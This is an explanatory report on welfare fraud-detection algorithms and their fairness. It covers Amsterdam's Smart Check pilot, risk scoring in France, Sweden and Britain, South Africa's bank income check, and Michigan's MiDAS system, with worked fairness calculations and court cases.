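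The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to internal documents cited in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city aimed to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city wanted to stop people from receiving money they would later have to repay, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

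### What the model predicted

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine". Like Rotterdam's model, it learned from many small decision trees, but it kept a separate total for each feature, so staff could see how much each one raised or lowered the score. An invented applicant might start at −0.5, gain 0.6 for having several addresses and 0.3 for an earlier benefit, and lose 0.1 because of their assets. The total is 0.3, which converts to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 0.57. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so an investigator would review this one and could see that the addresses raised the score most. Officials who handled the Dutch childcare model's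 cases had no such explanation.

It was less clear what the score predicted. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether an official had judged the case "worth investigating". The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and two officials could disagree about the same confusing bank statement. The label also did not separate lies from mistakes, and it had the same selective labels problem as Rotterdam's.

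### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city compared the model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, from which it is possible to work out what happened to every 10,000 applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 2,088 | 3,536 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 2,614 | 2,435 |
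| Not worth investigating, flagged | 1,370 | 1,768 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 3,928 | 2,261 |

"Blameless" here means that officials judged the application not worth investigating. Four measures of fairness follow from these numbers:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 3,458 / 10,000 = 34.6% | 5,304 / 10,000 = 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 1,370 / 3,458 = 39.6% | 1,768 / 5,304 = 33.3% |
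| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 1,370 / 10,000 = 13.7% | 1,768 / 10,000 = 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 1,370 / 5,298 = 25.9% | 1,768 / 4,029 = 43.9% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were also much more likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so someone who looked only at that measure could conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people.

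The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against equalizing the share of flags that were wrong, which it considered too narrowly focused on efficiency. The city could also calculate its chosen measure by checking only flagged applications. To calculate the share of blameless applicants who were wrongly flagged, it would have had to check unflagged applications too.

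The best measure of fairness depends on what a mistake does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a test only triggers a second look, it may matter most that it misses the same small share of cases in each group. When a decision puts someone in detention, equal treatment of innocent people matters more. Smart Check formally triggered only a second look, but this could include a home visit, so the city had good reason to worry about wrong flags.

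### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In these results, officials had judged 47.0% of the Dutch cases and 59.7% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. These are the base rates, and they leave 53.0% and 40.3% of the two groups blameless. The share of a whole group wrongly flagged is the risk to its blameless members multiplied by the share of the group that is blameless:

- Dutch: 25.9% × 53.0% = 13.7%
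- Non-Dutch: 43.9% × 40.3% = 17.7%

If the city had adjusted the model to flag 40% of each group, with 35% of the flags wrong in each, it would have wrongly flagged 14% of each group and met its own definition of fairness. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 35% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. With these base rates, the city's definition requires a higher risk for blameless non-Dutch applicants unless the model makes no wrong flags.

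A similar conflict arises when a city wants flags to be equally reliable and the model to find the same share of the cases worth investigating in each group. In 2017 Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together for any model that sorts people into two classes. In this section's terms:

share of blameless people wrongly flagged = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × d

Here p is the base rate, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and d is the share of cases worth investigating that the model finds. If w is one-third and d is one-half for both groups, the model flags 22% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants.

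According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), flags can be equally reliable and error rates equal across groups only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Some pairs of measures can be equal without either condition. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a model can have the same w and d in both groups if the city accepts a gap between blameless people in one group and those in the other, as in this example.

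A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, although it cannot eliminate bias by all of them while the base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the mathematics supports when it describes the problem as a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

The base rates come from officials' judgements about people whom other officials had chosen to investigate, so they do not show that non-Dutch applicants were less honest. If officials had been too quick to judge non-Dutch applications suspicious, their bias would account for part of the gap between 47% and 60%.

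### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

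The team responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. As a simple example, suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The team could then use these weights:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
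| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality is no longer correlated with the label, so the model is less likely to assign high scores based on features that are common among non-Western applicants. Weighting is reasonable if the original correlation came from biased labels, but if the correlation was real, the model learns something false. The city had no independent check on the labels to determine which was the case.

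In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. But among flagged applicants, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share wrongly flagged grew substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened too. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

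### People who wanted the city to stop

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. The Smart Check team presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, before the first test, the council advised the city to stop.

The council objected that the early version treated age as a risk factor, and that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection would apply even to a model that treated every group equally.

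The city removed age and some other variables, but went ahead. *Slimme Check* (2024), an article on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, calls the council's input valuable. That input did improve the list of variables, but the council had asked for something else and stopped working with the team. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to have approved the model. Given what Dutch benefit recipients had been through, their distrust was also evidence. By 2024, the council no longer existed.

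Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other biases in place, for example against women with a migration background. The elected city council had little chance to object because it first heard about the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot was due to start.

### The pilot

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although Openresearch.amsterdam says it started in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague then investigated it, and an official in another department made the decision. The entry, written before the results came in, said the model would judge applications better than staff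 and treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Instead, the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The bias also reversed:

| Selection method | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
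| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The increase in investigations is the easier result to explain. More than 50% of the training cases had the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose that 7% was the true base rate, and that the training data were evenly split and otherwise representative. Corrected in the same way as Rotterdam's scores, a score of 0.56 would then mean a probability of only about 9%. To flag only applicants with a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. (The 7% is a rough guide, because caseworkers flagged some people wrongly and missed others.)

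Lighthouse Reports likewise thinks the threshold was too low. Raising it would have been easy and would have reduced the number of flags, but might not have removed the new bias.

Some of that bias could have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large would arise about 16% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. This may be why Openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive, while Lighthouse Reports says new biases had emerged.

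Openresearch.amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports also disagree about the model's performance. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is better documented because it rests on counts the city calculated from the pilot data, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which makes any comparison with the caseworkers uncertain.

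De Koning and others wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council accepted his decision the following April. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

### Was stopping the pilot a success?

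In one sense, oversight worked. Before the pilot began, the city had required the model to treat applicants without bias and select better than caseworkers. Robodebt's managers had set themselves no such test. When the city could not convincingly show that the model did either, the alderman had a reason to stop that did not depend on a scandal, a court case or a stream of complaints.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, argues that by ending the pilot, the city also chose to return to caseworkers whose selections it knew were biased. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Both have a point. The city measured both methods but stopped only the model, which did not help the women and Dutch applicants whom caseworkers wrongly flagged.

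The strongest criticism is that the target was an official's opinion of whether an application was worth investigating, and every fairness test relied on that opinion. If investigators were more suspicious of one group, they would confirm more of the flags against that group, and the model's mistakes there would seem rarer than they were. A change in who checked the applications, or in how strictly they checked, could also have contributed to the reversal between the first test and the pilot.

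Amsterdam could have had two officials assess the same applications separately and counted how often they agreed. It could also have trained the model to predict overpayments above a certain amount, which would have been closer to the city's aim of preventing debts. That label would still have needed random checks. The city put more work into distributing mistaken investigations fairly than into establishing when an investigation was justified. This seems to explain the model's failure better than the choice of fairness measure does.

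### Since the pilot

In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Amsterdam's city executive replied to its audit office in October 2023 in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It promised that high-risk algorithms would need the executive's approval, and that it would discuss with the city council how to minimize bias.

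Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from spring 2024, describes the safeguards for human decisions. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. These measures could catch individual mistakes, but two colleagues who share the same assumptions may well agree. The draft does not mention the bias the city had measured among its caseworkers, although a note in it suggests possibly adding a reference to the analysis after the pilot.

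From 2021 to 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Since 2020, it had recorded only four complaints with the word "discrimination" in the description. It did not sort the complaints any further, so this number is weak evidence of how often discrimination happened. An applicant who receives a needless home visit also cannot tell whether caseworkers visit other groups less often.

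The draft's enforcement plans deal more directly with the confusion between error and fraud. Dutch social security treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. Amsterdam planned to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and mistakes, reduce fines further and shorten the repayment period for debts people had run up by accident.

The city has also built tools that make mistakes less likely. One retrieves benefit recipients' income data so they no longer have to fill in a paper declaration. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *support income settlement assistance oib* describes the declaration as error-prone and stressful. Since July 2025, another tool has identified qualifying requests for local tax relief, and an official makes the final decision, according to the register's *Discharge advice tool*. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm to find people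 who are entitled to social assistance but have never applied for it.

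## Claim checks in France, Sweden, Britain and South Africa up to 2026

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot of nearly 1,600 applications. National agencies check far more people, and of the four discussed here, only Sweden's had withdrawn its system by December 2026. France rebuilt its model, Britain kept one but denies that it refers anyone directly for fraud investigation, and South Africa still runs a bank check that a court declared unconstitutional.

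### France: scoring the risk of an overpayment

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, heads a network of local offices that pay benefits for children, housing, disability and low incomes. Every month it scores about 13 million households on how likely a check is to find an overpayment. The score is one of three ways the offices choose cases, according to a note by Cnaf. Another is to follow up inconsistencies that staff, computers or partner organizations detect. A check normally covers the whole file rather than one benefit, so a household that scores highly because of its rent may have to account for the rest of its file too.

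La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, has published source code for the scoring algorithm, with the variables and their weights. In a proposed amendment, Green members of the Assemblée nationale listed some of the circumstances that count against a household: having a dependent child aged 19 or over, changing rent several times in a year, receiving the disability allowance, or being a single mother. The algorithm selects fewer people with high incomes. The amendment would have banned selection by family situation, income or type of benefit, on the grounds that the vast majority of overpayments are honest errors.

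Several of these circumstances mark points where a household's entitlement changes or the rules get complicated. Suppose each change a family must report carries a 5% chance of a mistake. A family with one change a year has a 5% chance of making at least one mistake, while a family with four has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A model trained on overpayments will correctly give the second family a much higher score, although both families are equally careful and honest.

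In April 2026, Cnaf described the model as a tool for correcting errors, limiting overpayments and finding money that claimants are owed, and it doesn't claim to measure intent (Cnaf, 2026). That description is better than "fraud score", and early correction does spare families a larger debt. But the agency also uses checks to fight fraud, and its results combine fraud with unintentional errors. Cnaf stated that checks in 2025 found €1.27 billion wrongly paid because of claimants' errors, "deliberate or not".

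According to minutes published by Cnaf (2025), the agency's director told its ethics committee in June 2025 that local offices have precise targets, but that these are "global" and not set for individuals. This presumably puts less pressure on individual staff, but it is a weak safeguard, since the €25 million target that distorted the Dutch childcare checks was also set for an organization.

#### The 2026 model

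Since March 2025, France has prefilled the quarterly income declarations for its minimum income benefit and its in-work benefit with figures it already holds. A year later, claimants were approving 96% of declarations without asking for a change. Prefilling probably prevents more mistakes than any risk score could, and it made many of the old checks unnecessary.

Pre-filling also changed the data the model could learn from. Claimants can report that a pre-filled figure is wrong, but they rarely do, and most of the reports are mistaken, according to the ethics committee's October 2025 minutes (Cnaf, 2025). The model is 2.9 times as likely to select a household that has reported, in at least two declarations, that its income was €150 lower than the pre-filled figure. Cnaf built a second model to take account of pre-filling, and the two have run side by side since January 2026.

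The higher risk score makes statistical sense if most such reports are wrong. But someone whose employer really did overstate their wages must either accept a benefit that is too low or correct the figure and make a check of their whole file more likely. The agency needs people to report errors in its data, and it could deal with most of these reports by looking at the disputed payslip.

Households should face fewer repeat checks. The minimum gap between two checks was due to rise from 12 or 18 months to 24 months in March 2026, according to Cnaf's technical presentation of the new model (2026). Cnaf also expects staff freed from obsolete checks to move to cases selected by the model and to serious fraud, such as identity theft. The model may therefore account for a larger share of all checks. A 2026 finance report by the Assemblée nationale found that the fight against fraud had improved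 the yield of checks but reduced the number of cases covered, and that France still measured overpayments incompletely.

#### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. The refusal was implicit because the agency had not granted their request in time. One of their arguments, set out in a later brief by La Quadrature du Net, is that targeting single-parent families amounts to direct discrimination on grounds of sex.

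Ten more organizations joined the case in January 2026, and the claimants want the court to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. La Quadrature du Net said in a press release that it expected a hearing that spring, but no judgment had been reported by early December.

In April, the French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, took a position close to the claimants' in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). It criticized the excessive checking of certain groups, the loose justification for treating them differently and the poor evaluation of how automation affects the people it selects.

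In November 2025, Cnaf's own ethics working group noted that the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to abandon such models. According to the notes published by Cnaf (2025), the alternatives were to select people at random or to justify targeting very rigorously, and a debate about random checks would be "difficult to avoid". Random checks would be useful even if Cnaf keeps the model, because they would show how often low-scoring households are overpaid.

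### Sweden: what a random sample made visible

In 2013, Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a machine learning model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. The benefit compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child. A high score automatically triggered an investigation. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people with low incomes and people without a university degree, and that many of those flagged had done nothing wrong.

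In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports could show which traits raised a score, but not whether blameless people in one group faced a higher risk than in another. In Sweden the journalists could do this because the agency had also investigated a random sample of claims. An invented example shows what the sample adds:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with nothing wrong, estimated from a random sample | 8,000 | 8,000 |
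| Claims flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged claims with nothing wrong | 480 | 240 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a correct claim was flagged | 6% | 3% |

An agency that investigates only flagged claims can fill in every row except the second and the last. It would see that 60% of the flags were wrong for both women and men, and might conclude that the model was fair. It would also see that it had flagged twice as many women as men, but could attribute this to women making more mistakes. Only the random sample shows that women and men were equally likely to have made a mistake, and that a woman with a correct claim was twice as likely to be flagged as a man with one.

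The agency's research on wrong payments also had a selective labels problem. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) looked for the errors behind wrong payments of temporary parental benefit, starting from those the agency had already detected. The study acknowledges that this method is not comprehensive.

Amnesty International called for the system's immediate withdrawal in November 2024. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 into whether the selection complied with data protection law. Försäkringskassan took the model out of use during the inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY then closed the case, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

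This was a good result for parents, and it came about a year after the journalists published. But the case was closed without a ruling on whether the model was lawful. If Försäkringskassan builds another model, neither the agency nor the parents can rely on a decision about what the law allows.

### Britain: the advances model and a careful denial

People who need money before their first Universal Credit payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. A DWP model scores these requests, and a high score pauses the payment until a caseworker has looked at the request. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals.

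A fraud referral records that somebody suspected fraud. It is a closer proxy for deception than the French or Dutch label, but it isn't proof, and it reflects any tendency staff had to suspect certain applicants sooner.

The amount lost to fraud is also uncertain. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that between zero and £60 million of this (at most 7.5%) was lost to fraud, according to the fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Fraud may be low partly because of the checks, so the estimate doesn't show that the model is useless.

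DWP reports that the model achieves a threefold gain over random selection. If 4% of requests are fraudulent and this gain applies to the share of referrals that turn out to be fraud, then 12 of every 100 people whose payment the model pauses would be committing fraud. The other 88 would be waiting for money they were entitled to. The wait may be short, but these people have said they cannot manage until their first payment.

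The assessment, which DWP published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP weighed this against how often caseworkers rejected the requests after a referral. As in the invented Swedish example, referral outcomes cannot show the risk to honest applicants in each group. DWP still considers the model a reasonable and proportionate control, given the safeguards and the size of the fraud problem.

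In August 2026, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain reported that DWP had shown it classified information about the model, and that it was satisfied "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor (IMA, 2026). This is compatible with DWP's own finding, because the inputs are secret and could include proxies for nationality, such as a short record of living in Britain.

#### What the government told parliament

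In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, answered that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

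The answer may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to caseworkers, who decide whether to take further action. But it relies on a narrow reading of "directly", because an applicant whose payment stops because of a score has still been selected by a machine for a fraud check. The National Audit Office had also reported that DWP piloted similar models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing. DWP could have answered Spencer's question by counting referrals to caseworkers.

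Most of Greenwood's answer was about savings. The government has committed to saving £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, partly by employing up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff and extending Targeted Case Review. The total covers everything from organized crime to a pensioner's misreported savings, so DWP can meet it without reducing fraud much. DWP's annual random sample would show if it was making the savings without reducing fraud. Greenwood also cited the sample's results, which show that fraud has fallen from 3.0% of spending in 2021–22 to 2.2%.

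Britain has also had trouble with a much simpler tool. In 2025 the tax authority, which pays child benefit, stopped payments to families because it inferred from travel records that they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete, so a family whose return journey was missing could appear to have emigrated. As with Robodebt, the authority relied on one incomplete set of records and left families to prove that it was wrong.

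### South Africa: every deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 a month to about 8 million adults. To qualify, a person must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving income or financial support, with a threshold of R624 a month.

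The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) first checked applicants against government databases of taxpayers, students, public employees and people with unemployment insurance. These databases were often out of date because tax records could lag by 18 months and employers did not always report that someone had left. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded", according to May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*.

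SASSA then turned to the banks, whose data were far more current. The check now works as follows:

1. Each month, SASSA sends the banks a file of applicants and recipients.
2. The bank's software adds up all the money that came into each person's account in the previous month.
3. The bank tells SASSA whether the total exceeded R624.
4. SASSA uses the answer, along with its other information, to decide whether to pay the grant that month.

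The bank check only adds up payments, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the system as a lesson about AI. The check's weakness is which payments it counts. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 after the check found that she had additional income. She told the court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

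The check can also count the same money twice. Suppose a man sends his mother R700, and she passes it on to his sister to buy food for the household. Both women's accounts now show more than R624, so each loses R370, and the household loses R740 in total, which is more than the R700 it received.

Van Vrede told May that the chance of error was small. When someone complained, SASSA's IT department asked the bank whether its program had made a mistake, and by his account the answer always supported the bank. This is plausible, since computers rarely make mistakes in addition. But the procedure only checked the arithmetic, and people like Sibya were complaining that the money being added was not income.

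#### Why the High Court rejected the checks

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the South African government to court in 2023, with testimony from 79 people. Judge Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

Twala ruled that "income" in the regulations means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" means support from the state or from someone with a duty to provide it. One-off gifts are neither, so the bank check measured something different from the income and financial support that the regulations cover.

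The judge also found that SASSA kept using government databases even though both sides accepted that they were unreliable, and thought it absurd to expect applicants to correct them. He held that both kinds of check were unfair and unreasonable, and that the bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. But he accepted that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and allowed the application form to ask about gifts and donations as long as SASSA did not count them as income.

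Twala also concluded that the government kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money. This had some basis, since the government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for at most 10.5 million. When it tightened the rules in April 2022, approvals fell within a month from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. But several rules changed at once, including the income threshold, so the fall does not show how many people the bank check excluded. The ruling would have been just as strong without a finding about motive, because a check that does not distinguish burial contributions from wages is unreasonable even if the officials who chose it meant well.

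#### The government's defence

The National Treasury argues that the grant is meant for immediate need, so it makes sense to count any money a person can use to survive that month. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* (2026) reports from the appeal papers that someone who receives a R1,000 gift would not qualify that month but would qualify the next. This design is coherent and avoids Robodebt's mistake of assuming that income is the same all year. It works less well for money that someone is only holding for others or has to spend on a funeral.

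The Treasury also cites the cost, which it estimates at R70.6 billion a year for 16.8 million recipients, even without an increase in the grant. That is about twice the R35.2 billion reported for March 2025. Jason Brickhill, for the claimants, replied at the appeal hearing that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly instead of relying on checks that exclude people who meet them. He is right, because Parliament and voters can debate a lower threshold but can't easily see a saving that comes from outdated records.

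A lawyer for SASSA told the judges that replacing the automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis", and that people who were wrongly excluded could appeal, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. But the regulations that Twala examined barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so Sibya could not have sent in a letter from the undertaker. The claimants say that 99% of appeals fail and that the databases wrongly exclude people in 33% of cases (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A high failure rate is what one would expect when the appeal body sees only the record that led to the refusal, so the 99% doesn't prove that SASSA is nearly always right. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

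The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The appeal suspends Twala's order, so the monthly checks continue. The grant now runs until March 2028. The government has put off its plan for a permanent replacement until it knows the outcome, because the plan builds on the same rules.

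### What the agencies published, and what others had to obtain

Cnaf is now the most open of the four agencies about how its system works. It published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the code alongside a new ethics committee and charter. The committee's published minutes are unusually frank, and are the source of the finding that households which report lower income are 2.9 times as likely to be selected.

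Cnaf had earlier refused to disclose the code of any model it was still using, and its new openness has limits. The lawsuit began over the previous model, from 2018. The claimants formally requested that version's code on 28 January, and Cnaf had not answered by the time of La Quadrature du Net's February brief (2026). The claimants also obtained an internal study from 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), recognized the algorithm's discriminatory effects. Source code shows which circumstances raise a score, but a study of outcomes is more useful to a court deciding whether the effect is justified.

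DWP has done roughly the reverse, publishing a study of outcomes while keeping the model's inputs secret, though it did not volunteer the study at first. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, objected that the report mentioned a fairness analysis but said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns". The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

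DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias only after parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized it for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. DWP reasonably worries that fraudsters would adapt if they knew the inputs, but that concern doesn't apply to referral and outcome rates by age or disability, which Spencer was still asking for in October 2026.

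South Africa's rule was largely public. The R624 threshold is in the regulations, and van Vrede readily explained how the banks add up deposits. But the investigative organization Open Secrets had to obtain the contracts, which show that six banks will carry out the checks until July 2027. The contracts also cover seven other grants, including those for children, disabled people and pensioners, with a check every six months. When Open Secrets asked SASSA questions for its article, the agency told it to file a request under the access to information law.

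## Human reviewers and legal safeguards, and whether they work

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defends its advances model partly by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision, and most agencies that use risk scores offer a similar assurance. Governments often add an impact assessment and a right to an explanation, but they have seldom tested whether these safeguards catch mistakes.

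### Michigan, with and without staff

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and set the penalties, usually without staff involvement. The state also ran it on six years of old claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Michigan stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015.

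The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That was probably an early count of everyone accused, rightly or wrongly. The final count was 49,910 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which also gives the results for the cases that nobody had appealed:

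| | No staff involved | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93%, which comes from a first review of some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money, so neither rate means that the claimants had been paid correctly. But these people had not tried to deceive anyone, and the state had punished errors as fraud.

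At the time, Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at up to four times the overpayment. Someone who was mistakenly overpaid $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 in total. The state also seized wages and tax refunds. The state's auditor found in 2016 that many people missed the deadline to appeal because the state had not notified them properly, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

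By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action led to a further $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later, as Bridge Michigan reported. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that staff helped. But cases were not assigned at random, so the referred ones may have been stronger. Even with an investigator, more than four in ten findings were wrong, mainly because the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. It had done this in 72% of the reversals covered by its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which includes about half of the cases with staff involvement.

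This is Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits would seem to have hidden earnings. An investigator who accepts the average as evidence will repeat the software's error.

The later reviewers did better largely because the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the averaging. They therefore reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. New information from claimants accounted for only 15% of the reversals.

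In January 2017 Michigan banned fraud findings made without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). An earlier ban could have prevented many of the 34,200 wrong findings that involved no staff, but not the other 9,900, which a person had already handled.

### What people do with advice from a model

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two ways officials might misuse a model's advice. One is *automation bias*, trusting advice because it comes from a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. The other is *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

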